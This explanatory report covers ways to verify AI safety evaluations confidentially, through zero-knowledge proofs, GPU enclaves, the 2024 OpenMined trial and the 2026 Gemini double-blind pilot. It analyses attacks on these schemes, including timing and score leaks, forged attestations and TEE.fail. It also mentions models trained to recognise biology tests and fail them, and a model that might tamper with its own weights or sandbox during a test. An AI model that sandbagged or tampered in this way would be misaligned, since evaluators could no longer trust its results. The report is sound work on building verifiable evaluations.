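FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. Pogorelec notes that the developers don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The software that generates the zero-knowledge proofs has not been formally verified. A bug in it shouldn't let a false score through, because soundness depends on the verifier, but it could leak the model's weights.

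### Proving a slightly different model

Developers normally run models with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every step. The result depends on the order of the steps, which can change with the software and the number of requests the server is handling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that models can give different answers to the same prompt even when they always choose the most likely token. An honest provider could therefore fail a challenge.

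FlashProve and Sable avoid this by proving an integer version of the model, in which every rounding step is fixed. But this version behaves slightly differently from the original. On a standard text, Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B predicts a different next token at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's version differs from its original at 6.8% to 9.4% of positions. Benchmark scores change less. For two Qwen3 models, Solberg found differences of at most 1.6 percentage points on a broad multiple-choice test and 1.7 on school mathematics problems.

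An institute could accept differences of this size, but the developer would have to serve the integer version for later challenges to work. If the developer sells the floating-point version, the proved score is for a similar but not identical model.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to prove the floating-point computation itself. The prover commits to everything the model computed, but the proof checks only a random sample and allows for rounding. By default, this guarantees only that less than half of the computation, and fewer than half of the generated tokens, were wrong. That would expose a provider that used a cheaper model throughout, but it isn't strict enough for a benchmark, because a model may reason for a page and then answer with one letter, and changing that letter alters only one token. So far, Song has tested the main system only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

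### Models trained for the test

A valid proof shows that the committed weights gave these answers to these questions, but not why. South and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could train a model on the benchmark, prove its excellent score and then serve the same model, which would pass every check.

Requiring the developer to publish H(W) before it sees the questions only stops it from training the model on them after they are released. The developer could still have trained on similar questions, or on copies that leaked earlier.

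Proving what went into training is a separate problem. Peng and colleagues distinguish verifiable training from verifiable testing and verifiable inference. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs of training for models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, with proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token challenge. Frontier models train on trillions of tokens, so proving all of their training this way is infeasible. Even a proof that the developer used a certain dataset wouldn't rule out reworded benchmark questions in that dataset.

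A proof also can't show that the score reflects the model's full ability. Requiring the same hash in the test and in the product catches a developer that submits a weakened copy, but not one whose ordinary model has learned to recognise biology tests and fail them. Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software was in the cars it sold as well as the ones regulators tested, so its hash would have matched. The developer could also put an instruction to answer badly in a hidden part of the prompt, so the proof has to cover the whole prompt and the institute has to see it.

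Errors in the test remain as well. If the answer key is wrong, the developer can prove a wrong score.

### Secret questions, random answers and outside tools

In the biology test, the questions are secret too. South and colleagues' method hides them from the public by including a hash of the dataset in the attestation and treating the questions and answers as secret inputs to the proofs. An auditor can then confirm that two models took the same test. A zero-knowledge proof can assure the minister's office that the score is real, but it doesn't keep the institute's questions secret from the developer, who has to know them to make the proof. The institute could use each set only once, revealing it after the developer has committed to a model, but writing 200 new expert questions for every test would be expensive.

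Random sampling gives the developer another way to cheat. Most models choose each token partly at random, so a developer can run a question repeatedly and prove only the answer it likes. A model that gets a question right 90% of the time has an 88% chance of giving at least one wrong answer in 20 tries. Sable prevents this by fixing the random choices in advance with a number from the client. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check sampling. By default, each of its proofs checks only one token, the most likely one after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. A reply that the provider has cut short also passes as complete. Checking one token is enough for multiple-choice questions, but not for written answers.

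Written answers also need marking. If a second model marks them, the developer has to prove the grader's run too, using the grader's own hash and an agreed marking prompt. That could roughly double the computation, and the grader may still be wrong. For programming tasks, readers can run the code the model wrote if the developer publishes it. To keep the code secret, the developer would have to prove that it ran and passed the tests, which South and colleagues consider much harder.

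Agents receive inputs from outside the model, such as search results or the output of a command. The system Song describes does not guarantee that these inputs are true. A developer could make an agent fail by feeding it false error messages and then prove that the agent responded to them exactly as recorded. The institute could prevent this by running the tools on its own machines and signing each output.

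### Clues to the architecture

South and colleagues warn that their proofs reveal the general type of model, such as whether it is a transformer. Some of this is hard to avoid, because the verifier has to know which computation the proof is about. Proof size can also give clues, since a deeper model usually has a longer proof. *NanoZK* keeps the proof for each part of a layer about the same size whatever the layer's width, so the size doesn't reveal the width. Song aims to hide the number of layers, their width and the number format, but leaves hiding the kind of architecture to later work.

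## The first tests inside secure hardware, 2024 and 2025

Unlike a zero-knowledge proof of a score, an enclave can hide the questions from the developer as well as the weights from the institute. It also produces evidence of which program ran, and it runs at close to normal speed. But both sides have to trust the company that made the chip.

### How an enclave works

Early enclaves protected a single program. Newer ones, such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The cloud company can start and stop this machine but can't read its private memory. The processor encrypts that memory with a temporary key unique to each machine (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*).

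Running a language model at a useful speed also takes a GPU, and NVIDIA's H100 was the first to offer an enclave mode. The H100's memory sits in the same package as its processor and isn't encrypted, but a firewall stops the host computer from reading it. Data travelling between the CPU and GPU passes through a shared buffer that the host can see, so the sending side encrypts it first.

Before sending any secrets, a remote party checks the enclave through attestation:

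1. At the factory, the chip maker burns a unique secret key into the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the machine starts, the hardware hashes each layer of software. These hashes are called measurements. A common method keeps a running value m and replaces it with H(m, next layer), so the final value depends on every layer and on their order.
3. The chip signs a report of the measurements. Software inside the enclave can add data to the report, such as a new public key and a random number chosen by the remote party.
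4. The remote party checks the signature and the certificates, and compares the measurements with the values it expects.
5. If everything matches, it encrypts its data so that only the holder of the enclave's private key can read it.

The signed report has to include the public key. Otherwise the operator could pass on a genuine report but substitute its own key, as an impostor can in Diffie-Hellman key agreement. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report.

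The protected machine checks the GPU in a similar way. An H100's report has 64 records, and the machine compares them with reference values NVIDIA publishes for each driver and firmware version.

### What the parties take on trust

Most of this is the same cryptography that protects an ordinary signed and encrypted report, but a signature can't prove that a chip blocks outside access to its memory.

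| Question | What answers it | What the parties still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a genuine chip? | Signature and certificates | The maker certified only real chips and kept no copies of their keys |
| Which software is running? | Hashes in the report | The chip measured the software correctly |
| Can anyone read the questions on the way? | Key agreement and encryption | The private key stays inside the enclave |
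| Can the operator read them during the test? | Memory encryption and the GPU's firewall | The design of the chips and their firmware |
| Is the program itself safe? | Nothing in the hardware | The people who reviewed the code |

For this check, NVIDIA certifies the chip, publishes the reference values, and runs the service that reports whether a certificate is still valid. Someone else can run the verification software, but it depends on NVIDIA's certificates and reference values.

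Outsiders can examine only part of the system, because most of the GPU's security software is closed. Gu and colleagues tried to read roughly 4.2 million locations in an H100's control registers from the host. With enclave mode on, 1,042 still returned non-zero values, and no public document explains what most such registers do. They also found that commands sent to the GPU cross the shared buffer with their contents encrypted but some other details unencrypted.

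### The 2024 trial

OpenMined tried this approach in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and what was then called the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* as the first practical test they know of that used H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation between two organisations. The trial used nothing secret. GPT-2 stood in for one of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, stood in for the institute's test.

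Each organisation kept its asset on its own server, which ran OpenMined's PySyft software. The enclave was in Microsoft's Azure cloud and combined an AMD processor with an H100. Both sides had to change their firewall rules so that the servers and the enclave could communicate.

Each side also posted a mock version of its asset, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher from either organisation could use the mock versions to write and test evaluation code without seeing the real model or questions. The researcher then submitted the code with policies on what the code could use, when it could run and who would receive the output.

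Anthropic and the institute reviewed the code separately, and both had to sign it. They could check the enclave's attestation themselves and read a shared log of everything done in the project. Once both had approved, the researcher started the run. The servers sent the model and the questions to the enclave over encrypted channels, and only the researcher received the result. The enclave then shut down and erased any remaining data.

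The review matters because an enclave runs any code that the two sides sign. If a line in the program copied some of the weights into the results, the researcher would receive them along with a valid attestation.

### Twenty-eight minutes

Writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the test and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. (*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* says only that the evaluation ran in under two hours.)

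Trask and colleagues concluded that the main burden was agreeing on the computation. They expected ordinary engineering work to shorten the 71 seconds, but people in both organisations would still have to understand what they were approving. Participants said the process exposed them to a lot of technical detail, and suggested something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows users that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates.

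That conclusion fits the trial, but the 4% is a poor guide to a real evaluation. A test with thousands of long answers could run for hours, while reviewing its code might take no longer than it did for five questions. But reviewers with real weights to protect would presumably be more careful. The 28 minutes also doesn't appear to include setting up the servers or getting permission inside each organisation. For repeated tests, the two sides could save time by approving one standard program and reusing it with new questions.

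### What the trial left exposed

The trial revealed the model's full architecture to the outside researcher, because both sides had to approve all the code, including the code that defines the model. This was harmless for GPT-2, but developers of frontier models keep such details secret. OpenMined hoped to solve the problem with deferred execution, in which a researcher writes code against a model's interface and the enclave fills in the private parts later. Under this method, the institute would approve a program without being able to read all of it.

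Anthropic could also read the institute's program for feeding in the questions, though not the questions themselves. In a real biology test, that program might contain marking rules that the institute would rather keep private.

Larger models would create further problems. A frontier model needs many GPUs, and Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between the GPUs could reveal information about the model. They also hadn't worked out how to schedule large jobs or divide the computing bill. OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 trial had not achieved the central goal of protecting real confidential assets, but a 2026 test had.

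### Attestable audits

The trial was mainly for the two organisations taking part. A minister's office, or a customer using the model months later, would want evidence it could check for itself. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system at the University of Cambridge to provide this. It has three stages, each in a new enclave:

1. Preparation. If the model is too big for the enclave used in the audit, the developer can have an enclave compress it. The enclave publishes an attestation linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed copy.
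2. Audit. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test program and questions. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result. It also publishes an attestation that links the result to the hashes of the model and the test.
3. Use. Another enclave loads the model for customers and stops if its hash doesn't match the audited one. Each reply comes with an attestation linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

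The attestations go into a public log. The design resembles the zero-knowledge system of South and colleagues, but uses a chip's signature instead of a mathematical proof.

The signed data has to include the score, or someone could attach a different score to a genuine attestation. The paper's text lists the score among the signed data, but its pseudocode signs only the hashes of the model and the test, probably by oversight.

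Unlike in the 2024 trial, the developer doesn't have to see the test program. The auditor and a regulator agree on the program instead, and the enclave runs it in a sandbox, which keeps it from interfering with the rest of the system. Releasing only one overall result also limits how much a malicious program could leak about the weights. The model's code can also run in the sandbox, so a developer could keep its architecture private.

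The prototype uses SHA hashes, the elliptic curve Curve25519 and the AES cipher. Schnabl and colleagues note that a real system could use post-quantum methods instead.

### Cost of the prototype

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, so the researchers used a version of Llama-3.1-8B compressed to four bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic chat.

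| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, L40S GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%, but it more than doubled the cost, mainly because it required renting a larger machine, part of which had to stay outside the enclave. The paper gives the total cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure matches the four-core run without an enclave. Based on the table, the enclave run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run.

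At this speed, the enclave would generate 100,000 tokens in about 15 hours for $5.80, which is still cheap for an evaluation. Generating the same number of tokens under homomorphic encryption, with a model of similar size, would take weeks and cost thousands of dollars.

The lower accuracy matters more because testing a compressed model could make a developer's real model look less dangerous than it is. Part of the gap came from replies that the marking software couldn't read. Excluding those replies, the enclave's accuracy was 57.4%. The first attestation proves how the developer made the compressed copy, but not that the copy has the same abilities as the original. The institute would do better to test the full model on a GPU.

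### Enclaves with a GPU

Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version with GPU enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times. Later measurements suggest that the overhead can be much lower, but they vary widely.

Trask and colleagues had put the slowdown at under 5%, citing *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), but that study reports under 7% for most typical requests and almost none for its largest model. Wang, Waqas and Smith found larger losses on Google's cloud in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, a company in this field, tested the newer B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) and found that the result depended heavily on how they set up the software.

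| Source | GPU | Model or software | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 | Llama-3.1-8B | 7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 | Llama-3.1-70B, compressed | None measurable |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral-7B | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Well-configured software | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Standard software | 30–40% |

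Wang and colleagues give their losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed. The table divides by the normal speed.

Much of the variation probably comes from how often data moves between chips. The GPU calculates at full speed once the data is in its memory, but every transfer needs encryption. Even a 40% loss is small compared with the extra GPU time that FlashProve's zero-knowledge proofs need.

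Schnabl and colleagues noted that GPU enclaves couldn't yet span several GPUs, which ruled out the largest models. That limit seems to have eased, since Asad and Grunseid's tests include encrypted traffic between GPUs.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) attested evaluation results on an H100 GPU with an Intel processor. Its attestation report covers the hashes of the model, the test set and the score, along with the GPU's own attestation. The evaluations used Llama-3.1-8B and two smaller models. For common operations, the system added less than 11% to the running time of a machine already in enclave mode.

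PAL\*M also handles test sets too large for the enclave's memory. If the questions stay on an ordinary disk, the operator could change them after the enclave has hashed the file. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record together with its position as the enclave reads it, and multiplies the hashes modulo a large prime. The product is the same whatever order the enclave reads the records in, but changes if someone alters or swaps them. In one job on a collection of books, this raised the running time from 332 to 577 minutes. A test of 200 questions would fit in memory, and hashing it once would take almost no time.

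### Using more than one chip maker

An institute that doesn't trust one manufacturer could repeat the audit on enclaves from several. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the score more reliable, because each reader can choose which attestation to believe. But it puts the weights and the questions at greater risk, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose them. Researchers have found flaws in both AMD's and Intel's enclaves, so a developer might reasonably prefer to use just one.

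## The 2026 evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a GPU enclave

The 2024 trial used a public model and public questions, so a leak would have harmed nobody. On 27 August 2026, Google announced a pilot in which both sides had confidential material. Outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in Google's Gemini 2.5 family, on unreleased prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the prompts.

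In August, shortly before the pilot, Google Cloud and MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes benchmarks, launched a service that tests medical AI models on patient data in Google's enclaves. According to Mitchell's *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (2026), the service hides both the data and the model's code. The pilot seems to have been the first to do this for a large developer's proprietary language model.

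### The tests and what each side saw

AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran the first test. Its prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, and covered weapons of mass destruction, explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. No model had ever processed these prompts, and MLCommons had not shared them widely even within the working groups that defined the hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second test, using its own private prompts to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

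AVERI's test ran on one machine in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor in TDX mode and a single NVIDIA H100 GPU. OpenMined's PySyft software coordinated the test, as in 2024. The procedure that Trask and colleagues describe is also largely the same. Each side checks the enclave's attestation, uploads its assets and approves the code before anything runs. The main change is that either side can now redact parts of the code it submits. The party that rents the enclave can switch it off but has no other special powers.

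| Item | Google | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | No |
| Code that runs the model | Yes | Only in part |
| Prompts | No | Yes |
| Model's responses | No | Yes |

AVERI decrypted the responses and its staff marked them, although a diagram in the paper shows the enclave releasing only aggregate scores. The staff probably did the marking outside the enclave, in which case the attestation doesn't cover it. A minister's office reading such a score would then still have to trust the evaluator's judgement and arithmetic.

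Trask and colleagues report no scores, number of prompts, running time or cost. The pilot is therefore evidence that several organisations were willing to use the method, but it provides little information about Gemini. As in 2024, the main bottleneck was human coordination, including legal agreements and code review.

The choice of machine also reveals information about the model's size. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and Google loaded the weights uncompressed. If they take two bytes each and all of them sat on the GPU, the model has at most 40 billion parameters. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) note in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that developers can regard even the size of the weights as highly sensitive. A developer could hide this size by renting a much larger machine than the model needs.

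### Hiding code as well as data

In a classic puzzle, two millionaires want to know who is richer without telling each other how much they own. An enclave makes this easy. Both read a short program that compares two numbers, check that the enclave is running it, and type in their wealth, which is the only part kept secret.

An AI evaluation is harder because part of the program is secret too. In 2024 both sides had to read the whole program, including the code that defined the model. But if Google can hide its code, the evaluator has to worry that the hidden part will copy the prompts and send them to Google.

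Trask and colleagues' solution relies on the fact that all code consists of smaller operations, and the smallest ones, such as matrix multiplication, are not secret because every developer uses them. Suppose Google blacks out 40 lines that define one layer of Gemini. Inside the enclave, a tool called syft-restrict checks that those lines call only operations on an agreed allow-list, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers with the open-source library PyTorch. Operations that open a network connection are not on the list. The evaluator learns that the hidden lines do only permitted arithmetic, but not what that arithmetic is. An evaluator can hide its marking rules from Google in the same way.

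### How far the allow-list argument holds

The argument works against the simplest kind of theft, because code that can only do arithmetic can't email the prompts to anyone. However, hidden code also produces an output, which the rest of the program passes on. If an evaluator's hidden marking code could read the weights, it could use only arithmetic to divide a weight of 0.0731 by a million and add it to a score of 0.61, giving 0.6100000731. The enclave would then deliver part of the weights to the evaluator.

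Trask and colleagues want the evaluator's allow-list to contain only operations that don't leak the developer's secrets. But whether an operation such as addition leaks a secret depends on the data it uses, so the two sides also need to control which data the hidden code can read and fix the form of its output, for example as a whole number from 0 to 200.

Google's hidden code could also leak the prompts through its running time. It could repeat a multiplication whenever the next bit of a prompt is 1, which would slightly delay the answer token being generated. Whoever runs the host computer could then time the encrypted traffic and read off the bits. Two hundred prompts of 500 characters contain about 800,000 bits, and 200 answers of 1,000 tokens could leak a quarter of them at one bit per token. NVIDIA restricts precise timers inside the GPU's enclave mode to prevent timing leaks, according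 to Asad and Grunseid, but the host can still see when data crosses between the chips. Nothing suggests that Google did this. An evaluator could block the leak by releasing all the answers together and having the enclave send its traffic at fixed intervals, with some loss of speed.

The allow-list also can't show that the hidden code runs the right model. A weaker model uses the same multiplications as a stronger one, and so does a model trained to fail biology tests. McCann-Sayles and Verma, writing for the enclave company Tinfoil, say auditors benefit from being certain that they are testing the correct weights. A hash of the weights gives auditors that certainty only if they can link it to the product that customers use. Otherwise, the evaluator would have to rely on check questions, which have the same weakness here as under homomorphic encryption.

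Google didn't fully apply the method in the pilot. Gemini's software contains proprietary operations, and rewriting the model to use only open-source ones was too much engineering work for the project. As a result, the evaluators could neither read all the code nor have it checked against the list. Google told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement. The central new idea has therefore not yet been fully tested on a proprietary model.

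A sandbox may be more practical. The Attestable Audits design from Cambridge lets secret code perform any calculation but blocks its access to the network. The developer doesn't have to rewrite its model, and the two sides have to examine only the sandbox, although the timing problem remains. Google's model server already received requests through a channel between programs on the same machine, which doesn't require a network connection.

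Both methods depend on the software that enforces them. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026) describes a critical flaw in PySyft up to version 0.9.5. These versions didn't check submitted code for dangerous operations, and they ran approved code without proper isolation. If a reviewer missed one malicious line, an attacker could have taken control of the whole server. The pilot used version 0.10, which is outside the range GitLab lists.

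### Hashes that outsiders can reproduce

The evaluator can use a signed hash to confirm that the enclave is running a particular set of files, but not to learn what those files do. To learn that, someone has to build the program from readable source code and get the same hash. This is often impossible with ordinary software because build tools may insert the date or a folder name, which changes the hash.

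A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who starts from the same source gets an identical file. The evaluator can then rebuild the software or rely on someone else who has. If many people rebuild it, one honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution.

The pilot fell short here as well. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system and the hashes to expect, and an outside party has validated the build process. But each build uses Google's private signing keys, so outsiders can't produce the same file and have to trust that Google built the system from the published code.

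Even a reproducible hash covers only what the chip measured. A clear example comes from a different system, which WhatsApp uses to run AI on private messages without letting Meta, WhatsApp's owner, read them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them severe. In one, the enclave loaded some settings after it had measured its software. A malicious insider at Meta could have used one of those settings to make the enclave load extra code without changing the hash.

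A measurement, the code hash that the enclave signs, doesn't show whether the program changes while it runs. Trask and colleagues speculate that if an advanced model tampered with its own weights or sandbox during a test, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop at once. But they also warn that an administrator who could log in might change the code after the enclave had signed its hash. To detect a model making such a change, the enclave would need software that keeps checking itself during the run.

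### When the cloud operator owns the model

Some of the underlying software is closed. Nobody outside Intel can rebuild the processor's internal code, and Intel also certifies the chips. Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable because the evaluator has to trust the chip maker anyway. They add that every customer gets the same internal code, so a cloud operator can't give one customer a special version. An evaluator can also refuse versions older than one it chooses.

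The design assumes that the cloud operator and the chip maker won't collude. By this account, either could be dishonest alone without exposing the prompts. The assumption is reasonable when the cloud operator has nothing to gain from a test of another company's model.

In the pilot, however, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, built the enclave's operating system, and provided the service that signed and verified the attestation. Google's secrets were at little risk, since the weights never left its cloud. The evaluators took most of the risk. They wanted to hide their prompts from Google, but Google supplied much of the evidence that it couldn't see them. In principle, Google could have vouched for an enclave running different software, or for one that didn't exist, without help from Intel or NVIDIA.

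Trask and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that using Google's verification service increases the trust placed in Google, but they leave the problem to future work. Their general design avoids it by having each participant check the chip maker's signature directly. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, including the lead author, who is also at OpenMined.

The pilot still improved on testing through an API, where one misconfigured log could put the prompts into training data. To obtain the prompts from the enclave, Google's staff would have had to deceive the evaluators deliberately, probably with several teams involved, and hide this from colleagues. The pilot therefore protected the prompts well against accidents but less well against a deliberate attempt by Google. Moving the enclave to another company's cloud would protect the evaluators better, but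 Google would then have to trust that company with its weights.

A sufficiently deep independent review of the whole system would also help. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days examining Private AI Compute, another Google service that uses enclaves, but excluded the underlying platform, which is based on AMD's enclaves. The only outside validation that Trask and colleagues mention is of the process that builds the operating system.

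### Attacks on the memory itself

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 make physical access to servers a greater security concern. In each, the attacker fits a small device between a server's processor and its memory. Two of them, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. Battering RAM gave access to the private memory of Intel's older SGX enclaves and let an attacker defeat attestation for AMD's enclaves. WireTap extracted the key that SGX uses to sign attestations, so the attacker could forge them.

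The third attack, *TEE.fail*, came from researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix. It works on DDR5, the memory in newer servers, and requires equipment that costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). SC Media reports that the researchers exploited Intel's and AMD's deterministic memory encryption. The same data in the same place always produces the same ciphertext, so repeated patterns remain visible. The researchers used these patterns to recover secret keys, including attestation keys from fully updated machines.

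A stolen attestation key removes both of an enclave's main guarantees. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, the researchers forged an Intel report containing nonsensical hashes, and it passed verification at the highest level of trust. They could also use the keys to run AI programs with no protection while passing NVIDIA's checks. An evaluator would see a valid report, encrypt its prompts for what looked like an enclave, and send them to an ordinary computer whose owner could read everything.

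According to the same post, every Intel processor with TDX since the fourth-generation Xeon is vulnerable, which would include the one in the pilot. Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. Intel can't repair the memory encryption with a software update, and AMD plans no new firmware.

SecurityWeek points out that the attacker needs physical access to the machine. That is reassuring for most cloud customers, because a stranger would have to get into a guarded data centre, but less so when the company that owns the model also owns the data centre. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud operator couldn't recover readable data even by physically inspecting the memory, but TEE.fail shows that an operator could get the keys it needs without the chip maker's help.

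An attacker could also extract a key from a server they own and use it to impersonate an enclave elsewhere. The evaluator should therefore check where the machine is as well as whether its chip is genuine. Google's signature may help, since Google knows which machines are its own. The biology test would be safer in a data centre that neither the institute nor the developer controls, with staff from both inspecting and sealing the server before the run.

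### The cost in speed

Trask and colleagues again give the slowdown as under 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post, not from the pilot. Asad and Grunseid trace most of the delay on a single B200 GPU to the commands the CPU sends it, because encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each one.

In one test, the processor sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation. At 12 microseconds each, these should add 2.2 milliseconds per step, and the measured step time rose from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. The remedy is to record the commands once and have the GPU replay them all on a single instruction. With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them adds further overhead.

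| Source | Task | GPUs | Cost of enclave mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Text, well-configured software | 1 B200 | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Text, 2,048-token answers | 8 B200s | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Text, 256-token answers | 8 B200s | About 14% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training | 8 B200s | 10–13% |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | Text | 8 H200s | 7% |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | Text, with access to the model's internals | 8 H200s | 33% |

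McCann-Sayles and Verma give the increase in running time, so their 33% corresponds to a 25% loss of speed.

Short answers have a higher relative overhead because the GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while processing the prompt, and a long answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. Multiple-choice tests, which need the least computation under homomorphic encryption, are therefore among the least efficient to run in an enclave, though a loss of 14% is still small.

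Enclave mode also slows model loading. On the B200, data reached the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes a second in enclave mode and 51.6 without it. At those speeds, loading 80 gigabytes would take about 23 seconds instead of under two. The delay hardly matters if the enclave loads the model once.

Inspecting a model's internals is a more serious case, because evaluators may find signs of deception there that the model's answers don't show. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe tests by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain with GLM-5.1, an open model of about 744 billion parameters. The UK institute's inspection tool has to copy out values as each layer runs. It can't do that during a recording, so the processor has to send every command separately. In one comparison, a job took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with the tool in an enclave. Most of the added time comes from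 the tool, and a version that recorded the layers it isn't inspecting should be faster.

The largest models need several machines. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between machines, and Trask and colleagues name clusters of machines as their next step.

### What "double-blind" means here, and what a score reveals

In the pilot, "double-blind" meant only that neither side could see the other's secrets. In a double-blind medical trial, neither the patients nor the researchers assessing them know who received the drug, so expectations can't influence the result. AVERI's staff, however, knew they were marking Gemini's responses, and Google knew that its model was being tested, so "mutually confidential" would be more accurate.

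Markers who expect a well-known model to be safe may judge its borderline responses leniently. AVERI could blind them by removing model names and mixing in responses from other models. Blinding Google is much harder because it supplies the model.

If the developer also receives the score, its hidden code could use the score to leak information about the test. For example, the code could make the model fail every question whenever the name of a certain toxin appears anywhere in the test. The developer could then infer from a score of zero that the toxin is in the test. A whole-number score from 0 to 200 has 201 possible values, so each run can leak at most about 7.7 bits. At that rate, leaking all 200 prompts would take more than 100,000 runs, but one run is enough to answer a few yes-or-no questions about them.

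More detailed results carry more information. If the institute divides the 200 prompts into five subjects of 40 and reports a score for each, the limit rises to about 27 bits. The institute could reduce the leak by rounding the scores and allowing only one run per model. In the pilot, the evaluators received and marked the responses, so Google would have learned only what they chose to tell it.

PySyft doesn't provide all of these limits automatically. According to OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies*, which documents version 0.9.0, users have to write their own rules to release only aggregate results, restrict how much data leaves, or apply a differential-privacy budget. The two sides would have to agree on those rules before the run and review them as carefully as the test code.

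## Disclosing a dangerous capability without its method: December 2026

An evaluator can limit what a score reveals by rounding it, but some evaluation results are dangerous even to describe. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had such results. While testing unreleased models, their researchers separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wanted people to replace the weak cryptography quickly, but any detail they published could help someone attack it first.

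### The announcements

The companies told the US government first, in private. The public heard in stages:

- 2 December: The NSA, which breaks codes for the US government and protects its most sensitive networks, issued a joint statement with two other federal cybersecurity bodies. They said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a separate notice in which the NSA told operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography.
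- 3 December: Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, the NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels.
- 5 December: Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement confirming that the NSA had meant their findings.

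Nobody named an algorithm at any stage. By 6 December the public record looked like this:

| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Researchers at each company, separately |
| What kind are they? | Flaws in the underlying mathematics, not software bugs |
| What is unaffected? | The post-quantum standards of the US standards body NIST |
| How urgent is it? | No immediate threat to the public, but both companies will switch their own systems by mid-2027 |
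| Which algorithms are weak? | Withheld |
| How much weaker are they? | Withheld |
| Does an attack need a quantum computer? | Not stated; Whitehouse declined to say |
| What is the method, and exactly when did they find it? | Withheld |

CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reports that the weaknesses could range from a weakened mathematical assumption to a complete break. The NSA's guidance listed several encryption methods for network operators to remove. But Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that it didn't describe any of them as broken, and that none of them is approved for use on those networks anyway.

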